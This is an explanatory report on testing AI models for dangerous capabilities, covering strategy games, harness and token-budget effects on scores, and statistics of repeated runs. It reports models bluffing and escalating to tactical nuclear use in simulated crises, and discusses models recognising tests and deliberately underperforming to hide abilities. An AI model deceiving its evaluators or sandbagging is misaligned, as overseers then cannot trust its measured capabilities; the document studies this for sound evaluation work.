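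The stronger models may have been no better at bluffing, or the game may have hidden the difference. Luck in the deal decides many games, and the rules can limit how much a good liar gains. In Mafia, a related game, villagers who find that discussion only misleads them can ignore it and vote at random, and even a brilliant liar can do little to counter this.

In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear powers in 21 games. Each side chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The two sides moved simultaneously. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

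GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing badly.

The models also deceived each other with some skill. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

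The models' ranking depended on the scenario. In games with no deadline, Claude won all six of its matches against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was a poor strategist. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could account for some of the change.

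The models were playing a game in which escalation could win, so their nuclear choices are evidence about how they behave in a role and don't establish that they would launch nuclear weapons if given the chance. The win rates compare each model only with two others. No people played the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human players or better at achieving their goals. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

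### Why a game score can mislead

Long games are expensive to run, so testers may want to stop early and judge a run by its current score. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*. They took pairs of positions from recorded games and counted how often the position with the higher current score led to the worse result. Across eight strategy games, this happened in 8% to 68% of pairs, so in the worst game the score was a less accurate guide than chance.

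In Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, the figure was 26% overall, 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. One reason is that good players give up early points for larger gains later. A player who spends the early turns on settlers may trail one who goes for immediate points, then overtake them once the new cities have grown. Longer games can make the problem worse. The correlation between the current score and the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games but 0.12 in 80-turn games.

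Partial credit in other long tests could mislead in the same way. On a cyber range, a model that spends its first hours mapping the network might complete fewer steps by the halfway point than one that rushes ahead and gets stuck. If a token limit ended both runs there, the second model would score higher despite being the worse attacker.

Asking a language model to assess the position doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues showed five leading models pairs of Freeciv positions in which the one with the higher score turned out worse, and asked which would turn out better. The models were right 26% to 34% of the time, with GPT-6 Astra the best of them. They did much better on pairs where the higher-scoring position turned out better, which suggests that they were largely following the score. Warning them that scores could mislead barely helped.

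A better method is to save the position, play it forward to the end several times, and average the results. Liu and colleagues built software that does this for Freeciv. They used the results to train a small model as a judge, and it chose correctly in 77.5% of the misleading pairs. A tester could use the same method to measure how much one decision mattered, which is impossible in a real company or crisis.

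Even an accurate final score may reflect practice at the game more than general ability. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to play Freeciv. Its average final score rose from about 7 to about 23, and the share of games in which its civilisation was destroyed fell from 30% to about 4%. The tripled score does not mean that the model became three times as dangerous. A developer whose threshold used a Freeciv score would need to know whether the model had trained on Freeciv or anything similar.

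Time limits also affect which models do best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models play a war game against each other, either in turns or in real time. With unlimited time to think, models that reason at length did best. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, won 14%. In real time, slow reasoning was a handicap and faster models did better. The right time limit for a safety test depends on the threat. A fraudster can wait an hour for a model to write a good email, but an intruder whom the security team has just noticed needs a response much sooner.

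### Do results carry over to other settings?

Games are useful to a developer only if they predict something else. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) did the *GENSTRAT* study because they were concerned that performance on well-known games "may not cleanly transfer" to the setting a model will work in. Models are trained on a great deal of text about poker and chess, so they may do well from memory and then struggle when the rules change. The study's results were more encouraging than this concern suggested.

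One program generates two-player card games by varying the deck, the hidden cards, the betting rounds, the auctions and the scoring. It can produce a new game whenever an evaluator wants one, so no model could have memorised the right way to play it. In one game, each player has three private cards and can pay to peek at an opponent's card, and every King takes three points off its owner's score at the end.

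Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The researchers then built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' ranking on the card games predicted their combined ranking on the six new games, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. For individual new games, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88.

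The correlation may arise because better models are better at everything, so Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for each model's standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The correlation was still 0.90, although with only ten models the plausible range ran from 0.34 to 1. The games therefore seem to measure something in common that a general leaderboard does not measure.

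This is the best evidence so far that strategic skill carries over from one game to another, but it covers a narrow range of games. Each card-game match was a single deal, so it didn't test whether models could learn about an opponent or keep track of a long plan. All the games had two players and came from the same software. Models can also rank the same way on two tasks without being equally capable at both. The best of ten models at a simple card game might also be the best negotiator of the ten and still negotiate worse than an ordinary salesperson.

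The researchers also did not test whether the ranking predicted performance on harmful tasks. Nobody appears to have shown that a model's results in Civilization, Diplomacy or a simulated business predict how well it attacks a defended network or persuades someone to hand over their savings.

### The case for a threshold on strategic ability

Some people think developers should have a threshold for strategic ability itself. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the milestone to watch for is a "strategically superhuman" agent, one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post says such an agent would typically need to predict what people and groups will do, persuade people and build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years, changing course as circumstances change.

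According to this argument, a system with these abilities wouldn't need many others. Even if it couldn't do physical work itself, it could pay or persuade people to do it. An AI system could therefore threaten humanity's control of its own future well before it was better than people at everything. On this view, broad terms such as "artificial general intelligence" distract from the abilities that matter most.

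The main objection to a threshold on strategic ability is that thresholds normally start from a particular harm, and being good at strategy doesn't imply one. Winning at Civilization, for example, doesn't hurt anyone. Strategic ability is also much of what makes a model useful to a company or a charity, so the threshold could restrict a model for being useful.

Supporters can reply that strategic ability contributes to many harms. An attacker inside a defended network has to predict what the defenders will notice. A fraudster has to know when to push and when to wait. A model working secretly against its developer would have to guess whether a tempting opportunity was a trap, and whether other models would help it or report it. If the same ability underlies all of these, testing each danger separately could miss that they are all becoming more serious at the same time.

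*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this reply. The researchers had GPT-5.1 review 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks, and it classed 604 (37%) as involving strategic interaction between several parties. But in some of these cases, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, the danger comes from the rivalry and would exist even if the models were poor strategists. The figure therefore doesn't show how many risks depend on a model's strategic skill.

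Cobben and colleagues then turned these risks into 1,535 short scenarios, in which a model makes a single choice, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The 15 models tested failed to choose the action that was best for everyone in 39% of cases on average. The scenarios connect games to named harms more explicitly than the other tests do, but they measure a model's choices, not its capability. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, made the best choice 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the far more capable GPT-5.2. A developer couldn't use such scores to tell which model would be the more effective adversary.

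One reader of the forum post pointed out that people will have better AI tools too, so a threshold based on "the best groups of humans" will keep rising. The author accepts this. A developer could deal with it by tying the comparison to a particular year, as OpenAI does for biology.

Another reader observed that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money can't do much. The author replied that such an agent wouldn't count as strategically superhuman, because the definition includes having the resources to act. This makes the definition more realistic, but it also means that an unchanged model could cross the threshold if someone gave it a large budget. A developer can't test for that before release, so it would have to state the resources in the threshold, much as Magic did when it specified an attacker's time and computing budget.

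The supporters have a good case for measuring strategic ability, but a weaker one for making it a threshold now. When strategic ability contributes to a known harm, a developer can usually test it as part of that harm, by adding defenders to a cyber range or a suspicious customer to a fraud test. The result would then give direct evidence about the danger. A separate threshold would add most for harms that nobody can reproduce in a test, such as a model slowly gaining influence over several years, but a game lasting a few hours is the weakest evidence for those harms.

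Games, like question sets, might be more useful for ruling out a capability than for showing that a model has one. The Werewolf results gave a little reassurance of this kind about models from early 2026. But Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than Claude Opus 4.6, misled its opponents effectively in Payne's simulated crises. A model that bluffs badly in one game may bluff well in another, so a developer would need to see failures across several different games before ruling out the capability.

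### What a game would need to serve as a trigger

Before a developer uses a game score to decide whether a threshold applies, it should be able to show that the score predicts performance on a harmful task. It could run a range of models on both the game and a safe substitute for the harmful task, such as a cyber range with active defenders, and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on the task of interest, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

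That minimum is easy to reach for the wrong reason, because newer models tend to be better at both tasks. Suppose that scores on a game and a cyber range have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with a measure of general capability. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third measure is:

*r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the game and the range, and *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are their correlations with general capability. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01 and the denominator is 0.19, so the result is about −0.05. Game scores explained 64% of the variation in range scores, but they added almost nothing to what the developer could have learned from an inexpensive general benchmark. Shadarevian and colleagues' check against LMArena is a good example to follow, with a harmful task in place of the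 new games.

The developer also needs human scores to compare with the model's. Many hobbyists can beat Civilization's built-in opponents at a moderate difficulty setting, but nobody has measured how they would do through CivBench's 76 tools, where they would lose the advantage of seeing the screen. The fairest comparison would have experienced players use the same tools and playbook as the model. For a threshold based on the best human groups, the developer would have to recruit strong teams, which would cost far more than running the model.

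In simple games, models can be measured against perfect play, a fixed standard that doesn't depend on which other models take part. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 of their 50 games and found that five leading models roughly broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The best models therefore have little room left to improve in those games, and the hardest games were too large to solve.

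Finally, the game has to separate models near the level that matters. CivBench couldn't separate its models at all by their results. Shadarevian and colleagues' games easily separated strong models from weak ones, with the best and worst differing by about three chips per game. But much of that gap came from one old model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the top six overlapped even on the eight hardest games. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with other leading models, which these games are least able to tell apart.

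No game described here meets all three requirements. A simulated business may be the easiest to improve, because a developer could build one around a specific danger, such as a model trying to earn enough to rent its own computers. The amount the model would need to earn is a natural trigger, people could attempt the same task, and a score in money has no obvious ceiling. The developer would still have to show that simulated customers and suppliers are about as hard to deal with as real ones.

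## Getting the model's best performance

In the first runs of CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better harness, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case to warn against treating a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

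A capability threshold concerns what someone could do with a model, so the tester has to estimate what a capable user would achieve with it. Such a user will look for the best tools, pay for enough computing and try again after a failure. The developer also has to allow for better harnesses that people build after the model's release, which could bring an unchanged model up to a threshold within months.

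### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks. The games show how much a harness can change a score, though they don't measure a dangerous capability. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes a move by pressing a key or selecting a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to discover them by trying things and then apply them on harder levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

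The score depends on how many actions the model needs to finish a level, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and the foundation limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human figure. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

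Every model used the same minimal harness. After each move, the harness kept the model's short written reply but discarded its private reasoning, the longer working-out that precedes it. Once the game record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), traces showed its model GPT-5.6 Sol thinking for a long time before each move but making little progress, because it had to work out the game afresh every turn.

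OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other replaced old messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on the day of the model's launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the minimal harness "Standard" and the one with OpenAI's memory features the "Provider Adapter". These are the scores on games that the foundation keeps private, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

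| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

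ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap this large at every level of effort.

If a threshold depended on this test, the developer should use the 99.9% result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer, so a capable user would have had them from the start. The better result also cost less. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra did far better with the adapter than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

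Astra's 62.7% is more useful for comparing models because it came from the Standard harness, as did Sol's 7.8%. Many reports compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. On the same harness, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. A developer needs to keep the harness the same when tracking progress and use the best one it can get when deciding on a release.

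The foundation had good reason to distrust specialised harnesses, because it wants to measure a model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. In an early trial, a harness that researchers had developed on three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a different game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence. But an AI-assisted attack that steals a company's data does the same harm whether the model or a person supplied the ingenuity. For a threshold, the trial is a reason to try several harnesses before concluding that a model can't do something.

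Harnesses can also improve after a model is released. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the Standard harness in July. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, later claimed 99.95% for the same model with its own harness, and TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also completed every level. Strands Agents probably used the public games, where a high score is weaker evidence because, as the foundation has shown, software can get 100% just by replaying human moves. Still, a developer that had cleared a model because it scored 30% would have reason to test it again.

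### Tools, memory and instructions

A model may also do better if it can write its own tools. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to plan routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Almost any attacker can run code too, so evaluations for a threshold should measure this combined performance.

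In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six agent designs on CivRealm, a test that uses the strategy game Freeciv. All six used the same language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and each played ten games of up to 150 turns. The researchers' own design, also called SAGA, turns map coordinates into short sentences about what is nearby and in which direction. It lets the model look up details when it needs them, and it makes separate plans for areas such as cities and the army. Every six turns, it reviews progress and sets new goals.

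SAGA averaged 60.7, while the other five designs averaged between 35.4 and 47.8. Its lead over the best two could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06 and 0.10), but it constructed clearly more buildings than any of the five. When the researchers removed the look-up tools, SAGA's score fell by about half to 30.9, below every other design. The weaker model GPT-4o-mini averaged 51.2 with SAGA, slightly more than Doubao-Seed-1.8 averaged with any of the other designs.

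Under the other designs, the model tended to build up its armies and neglect investments that pay off slowly. Jin and colleagues blame designs that put the whole game state into one prompt and ask for every plan at once, which draws the model's attention to whatever seems urgent. A tester who saw only those games might have concluded instead that the model was bad at long-term planning.

Skilled people need time to build better tools, and the tester has to check that the tools work. When a model has poor tools or memory, the traces show it repeatedly working out the same facts, forgetting what it has tried, or making sensible decisions from wrong information.

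Instructions can supply knowledge that the model would otherwise have to discover. SAGA's prompts include expert advice on what to pay attention to, and CivBench gives every model the same playbook. A model can also write its own advice. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues had each design review its finished game and write lessons for the next. Between the first game and the fifth, SAGA's score rose from 57 to 90, and its two strongest rivals improved from 35 to 80 and from 31 to 81. One design's score fell from 23 to 17. All five games used the same map, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with it.

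Advice is easy to give once someone has written it, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the instructions contain the plan of attack, success shows that the model can carry out a plan, but not that it can devise one. The tester should therefore give the model what the assumed attacker would know. A novice might know only the name of the target, while a professional could explain how such networks usually work. A trace in which the model competently solves the wrong problem, or stops as if the task were complete when it is not, suggests that the instructions were at fault.

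### Token and time budgets

A model working on a long task uses tokens to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. If it runs out of tokens before it finishes, the tester records a failure that a larger budget might have prevented. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, without a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

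AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the most relevant to a threshold. When AISI raised the limit on its separate hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' estimated time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

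AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, describes the pattern. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

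Performance on cyber ranges hasn't yet levelled off as token budgets increase. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit in AISI's evaluation.

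Attackers can often afford these budgets. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's separate hacking tasks cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. AISI paid $85 for 100 million tokens on The Last Ones with Claude Opus, so a billion tokens would cost about $850 at the same rate. That would be a lot for a tester who needs hundreds of runs, but not for a criminal hoping for a large ransom.

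A run that was still making progress when it ended is the clearest sign that the budget was too small. If the model spent its last few million tokens repeating a failed approach, more tokens would probably have helped less. A tester can also plot the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the model could probably do better with more tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding the point where a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

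Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. It also cautions that newer models generally benefit more from a large budget. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, so a fixed limit can make progress look slower than it is.

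Limits on time and turns can also lower a model's measured performance. *RangeFactory* (2026) tests models on 1,148 simulated network attacks, with one hour and 300 turns for each attempt. Even with fuller information about the task, the best model failed on nearly half. Running out of time or turns counted as a failure, so that figure can't show how often the model would have failed with a day to work.

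### Attempts, refusals and extra training

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a tester should allow more than one attempt. But how the tester divides the token budget matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts helped most on questions that needed no tools, and least where the model had to work in an environment that changed as it acted. On The Last Ones, a tester who split 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts would have seen no model finish, because each attempt would have had only 10 million of the 30 million tokens needed.

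McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one version, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark in their main experiment, but the benefit of feedback varied by task. An intruder knows at once whether a password works, so a cyber test can reasonably give that feedback. Someone following a laboratory protocol might wait weeks to learn that it had failed, so a biology test that reports errors immediately would give the model too much help.

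Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a short run costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, while a long run costs $9 and succeeds 30% of the time. Each success then costs $40 with short runs and $30 with long ones, so a rational attacker would choose long runs. Beyond some point, further tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong, and the cost per success rises again. That point is a sensible token limit for modelling a criminal on a budget, but a government that badly wants one particular target may spend more.

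Kapoor and colleagues point out that estimating a model's average performance takes a large sample, but a few expensive runs may be enough to find out what it can do at its best. However, they recommend also reporting the success rate per dollar or across many attempts.

Refusals need separate treatment because they conceal a model's abilities without removing them. *RangeFactory* counts a refusal as a failure, which makes sense for measuring how an ordinary product behaves. In a threshold evaluation, counting refusals this way would hide capabilities the developer needs to know about. Attackers may find wording that gets round a refusal, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can try to train the refusals away. The tester therefore needs a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse, with any classifiers switched off.

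Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to get such a version, and whoever holds it has to guard it carefully. Open refusals are easy to find in the traces. It is harder to spot a model that doesn't refuse but gives vague answers, leaves out a crucial step or stops early, so someone has to read the unsuccessful runs as well as count them.

Finally, a developer can train the model further in the skill being tested, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because attackers can train those too, but it is also relevant to closed models whose weights someone might steal. Extra training requires computing power, specialists and suitable examples. The practice tasks must differ from the test, or the model may improve only at the test. A model that keeps making the same basic mistake despite good tools and clear instructions is a likely candidate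 for extra training.

### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or more training. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might also learn what it was missing if given a longer attempt. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing of the present kind can't solve this problem.

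Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, because a developer then only needs to know what attackers could get the model to do. If testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, their failure to do so is evidence that the attackers would fail too. Testers can gain that advantage by using versions without safety training and by training the model for the task, provided that attackers can't get the weights. They think testers could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a government, and they doubt that testing in 2024 was good enough to meet these conditions.

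The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly to hide them. In February 2026, Anthropic had another model look for signs of this in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and researchers checked the suspicious ones. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding no explicit cases but warning that subtle underperformance could easily escape such a check. Anthropic also found that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. thezvi suggests looking for dangerous skills that seem oddly weak compared with related harmless ones.

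One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a release decision doesn't require proof of an upper bound. A developer could state exactly how hard it tried to get the model's best performance and add a safety margin for what it might have missed. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the expected load, but they know a good deal about how steel and concrete vary. A margin for a model is harder to set because the gap between a model's first score and its best has ranged from almost nothing to 20-fold (from 5% to 100% in the Naptime case).

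A margin wide enough to cover the larger gaps could be impractical. In the earlier example of a 40-hour danger level, the trigger was 10 hours without any allowance for poor elicitation. When AISI raised the token limit, its estimate rose sevenfold. Allowing for a gap that large would lower the trigger to about 1.4 hours, which the leading models passed long ago.

The reply works better if the developer first makes the gap small through elicitation. The developer should keep improving the harness, budget and training until further changes add little, then ask a separate team to try a different approach. If that team does no better, the developer has reason to use a modest margin. The developer should report the time and money spent, the tools and instructions used, and whether success was still rising at the token limit.

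The developer could then claim, for example, that a criminal group with $100,000 and access only to the released product is unlikely to get the model to break through a defended network within the next six months. Barnett and Thiergart are right that this claim does not set an upper bound on the model's abilities, but it is specific enough for a release decision. The developer would have to test again if someone stole the weights or published a much better harness.

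## Deciding how many runs are enough

Even with the best harness a developer can build, a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A developer that sees three successes in ten runs has to work out what true success rates could have produced that result, and whether ten runs are enough for its decision. Luck is a bigger problem in long tests than in question sets, because chance events have more opportunities to change the result of a long run, and long runs cost too much to repeat hundreds of times.

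### Why identical runs end differently

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks among them at random. Testers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but runs still differ because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks first.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs. It tested three models on the 500 software faults of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperatures, and repeated each combination ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a temperature of zero didn't reliably reduce the spread.

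Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair at zero temperature, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole folder and fixed the fault.

The environment adds its own variation. CivBench, the test built on Civilization VI, starts every game of a scenario from the same map and random seeds, but games can still develop differently. Andrews and colleagues found that scores spread out as games went on. The margin around each model's average score grew from between 5 and 13 points at turn 50 to more than 80 at turn 150, while the averages rose only about fourfold.

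Some variation between runs comes from the testing infrastructure. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits, retries and timeouts among the causes, and counts any answer that timed out after two minutes as wrong. That makes sense for measuring a product, but a server fault doesn't show whether a model can break into a network. Testers can discard and repeat such runs if they decide beforehand which faults qualify. Otherwise they may look for faults only in the runs whose results they dislike.

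Scores can vary more between repeated runs of the same test than they do when the test is deliberately changed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. The study varied the instructions, time limit, language model and other settings, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the language model alone, about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

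Completion varied too. On an RNA-folding task, 72% of the configurations finished some of their five runs but not others. These runs lasted at most 20 minutes and used mid-sized models, so the 54% may not apply to a day-long test of a leading model. The 54% also depends on how different the configurations are. Wiedmann and colleagues compared agents given no extra information with agents given a full recipe, and comparing more similar configurations would have shown an even larger share of noise.

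### How errors compound

In the earlier 100-step example, a model that got each step right 99% of the time finished about 37% of its runs. If the task has 300 independent steps, all of them necessary, its chance of finishing falls to:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the model's error rate fell by half, to 0.5% per step, the model would finish 22% of its runs, more than four times as many. This is one reason success on a long test can seem to appear suddenly between two versions of a model.

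Real agents may do much better, since a model with 99% accuracy that repaired nine in ten of its errors would finish about 74% of its runs. Many steps are also dispensable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace. An agent can recover from a failed search by repeating it, but it can't take back a message it has sent.

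Errors also make runs longer. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A tester who assumed that all 80 steps in the trace had to succeed would predict a success rate of 45% at 99% accuracy per step, while counting only the 20 necessary steps would give 82%. The steps also aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands its task at the start will probably make many related mistakes. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate from accuracy on single steps and has to run the whole task repeatedly.

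### What ten runs can show

On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and a newer version in six. To find which true success rates fit such a result, a tester can use the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give a range of 11% to 60%, and six in ten give 31% to 83%, so the ranges overlap a great deal. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them in ten runs each, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

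Whether ten runs are enough depends on what the developer wants to know. Ten runs of each version can't establish that the newer one is better at this range. They can be enough if the developer only needs to know whether the success rate is above 5%. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 1% of the time, so even the older version's three successes are strong evidence that its rate is higher than that.

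Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails all *n* runs, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on The Last Ones, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The table shows how slowly this upper limit falls with more failed runs. It also shows the cost and playing time if each run were a game of CivBench, where each game costs $31 to $229 and takes two to eight hours.

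| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $300 to $2,300 | 20 to 80 |
| 23 | 12% | $700 to $5,300 | 46 to 184 |
| 59 | 5% | $1,800 to $13,500 | 118 to 472 |
| 299 | 1% | $9,300 to $68,500 | 598 to 2,392 |

Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% level of significance, needs this many runs of each model:

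(1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.3² ≈ 42

The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is more conservative and would need nearly 50 runs per model. At CivBench's prices, 42 runs cost between $1,300 and $9,600 per model. Playing all 84 games one after another on a single computer would take between one and four weeks.

That is affordable for a large developer, but a 30-point gap is very large. To tell a 30% success rate from a 40% one, the tester would need about 356 runs of each model, at $11,000 to $82,000 per model. Scores on question sets vary less because they average over many tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, repeated scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a single cyber range with a 30% success rate, the standard deviation of the rate measured over ten runs is about 14.5 points.

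### Which measures separate models

If wins are too rare to compare models, a tester may be able to use another measure from the same runs. The intraclass correlation helps to choose one. It is the share of a measure's variation that comes from differences between models:

intraclass correlation = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

Values range from near 0, where the tester can infer almost nothing about the result from knowing which model played, to near 1, where runs of the same model look alike and different models look different. The table gives some of the values that Andrews and colleagues calculated from the 19 CivBench games on the ordinary map. The last column gives the number of runs per model needed for 80% of the variation between the models' averages to reflect real differences. This number is 4 × (1 − *r*) / *r*, where *r* is the intraclass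 correlation.

| Measure | Intraclass correlation | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Map explored by turn 100 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Map explored by turn 50 | 0.46 | 5 |
| Number of turns played | 0.20 | 17 |
| Science output at the end | 0.04 | 99 |
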